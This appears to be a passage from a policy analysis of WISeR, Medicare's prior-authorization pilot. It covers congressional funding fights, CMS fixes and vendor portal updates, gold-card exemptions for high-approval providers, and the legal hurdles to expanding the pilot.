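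WISeR doesn't appear to have come up in the negotiations. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes arguments over the Iran war, defense spending and the White House's list of additions, which ranges from missile defense to hemp products. Lawmakers could still add a ban at the last minute. If they simply extend current funding, as they did in September, the pilot will continue.

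Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. A long stopgap funding bill would let them write the final spending bills for the year, and *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, notes that they could revisit the policy conditions attached to the money. That is probably their best chance to end WISeR. The House committee's draft bill expires with the old Congress, but Democrats could copy its ban on funding WISeR into a new one. Trump would then have to reject an entire government funding package to save one Medicare pilot. But a funding ban normally lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, so Congress would have to keep renewing it.

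The SMARTER Care Act has worse prospects. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and win 60 votes in the Senate, where no Republican was willing even to debate repeal in July. Trump could also veto it, and The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) notes that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats probably can't reuse the fast-track procedure they used in July, because its 60-day window opened in May.

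Getting information should be much easier. The majority runs the committees, so Democrats will be able to hold hearings on WISeR and subpoena documents without the president's signature. They could demand the vendors' software tests and CMS's audits, neither of which EFF has obtained.

### What CMS has said and changed

CMS doesn't appear to have responded in detail to the records EFF published in October. Hanson asked the agency for comment and reported no answer. The administration generally holds that the pilot has had early problems but is worth keeping. At a Senate hearing in April, Kennedy acknowledged that there were "probably kinks" and defended the program, according to Citizens' Council for Health Freedom's *WISeR Introduces Prior Authorization Requirements into Traditional Medicare* (2026). The council is a free-market group that also wants to end WISeR, so the opposition isn't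 confined to Democrats.

CMS has done more than its public statements suggest. It demanded corrective action plans from Virtix and Innovaccer. It also began allowing partial approvals in April and later revised the requirements for epidurals. Some vendors have fixed everyday annoyances too. Virtix Health announced in its *July WISeR Updates* (2026) that its portal now fills in the details of an earlier request when a clinic resubmits. Staff can also copy and correct a dismissed request instead of starting again, and they can search and sort cases by patient or doctor. Clinics had complained about several of these problems, so the changes should save them time, but they don't show whether Virtix now answers faster or denies fewer valid requests.

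The most important change for doctors is an exemption for providers with high approval rates, often called gold carding. CMS was only exploring the idea when it announced WISeR in 2025. The exemption is now in effect in Washington, where Virtix notified the first qualifying providers on 1 June 2026 and set the next evaluation for 1 October.

Exemptions are a sensible way to reduce paperwork, since they let a vendor concentrate on clinics whose requests often fail. They also answer part of the complaint that WISeR treats every doctor as a suspect. But the October evaluation covered requests from 1 January to 7 July, which includes the chaotic first months. Suppose a clinic sent 20 requests in that period, and Virtix denied five of the first ten and approved all of the last ten. The early denials would hold the clinic's approval rate to 75%, below the 80% that Virtix requires for an exemption.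 CMS could avoid this by letting vendors count only the latest few months or exclude denials they later reversed.

### Will WISeR expand?

Some coverage makes expansion sound more settled than it is. TechTarget, citing EFF's documents, wrote in November that CMS "still plans to expand the model." The main document on expansion is the June 2025 investment plan, which predates the launch and, as EFF correctly says, lists services that CMS could add in later years. TechTarget also lists the exemption as a planned change, although it was already in effect in Washington.

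| Possible change | Status |
|---|---|
| Exemptions for providers with high approval rates | Operating in Washington since mid-2026 |
| Deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for spinal stenosis | CMS planned to include them at launch, then postponed them |
| More companies, regions and services | CMS has said it may add them in future years |
| Air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans, and drugs without public coverage criteria | Ideas in the 2025 investment plan |

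The two postponed procedures seem the most likely additions because CMS has already judged them suitable. The investment plan's ideas would change the pilot much more. CMS chose the current services partly because they are typically elective and have public coverage rules, while the plan describes its list as services that would need authorization on "a more urgent or emergent basis." A three-day wait that is annoying before a knee operation could be dangerous for someone who needs an air ambulance. For drugs without public criteria, doctors would also have no written policy to compare with a denial.

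CMS has not announced that it will add any of these. The idea may have been one of many that staff wrote down and dropped, and the delays of early 2026 are a strong reason not to pursue it.

Expanding WISeR nationwide would be harder than adding a service to the pilot. The law that lets CMS run pilots requires the agency to issue a formal regulation before expanding one, which normally means taking public comments. The health secretary must find that expansion would save money without reducing the quality of care, or improve care without raising spending. CMS's chief actuary must also certify that expansion would not increase Medicare's spending. The actuary's office reportedly warned that vendors would have a reason to deny claims.
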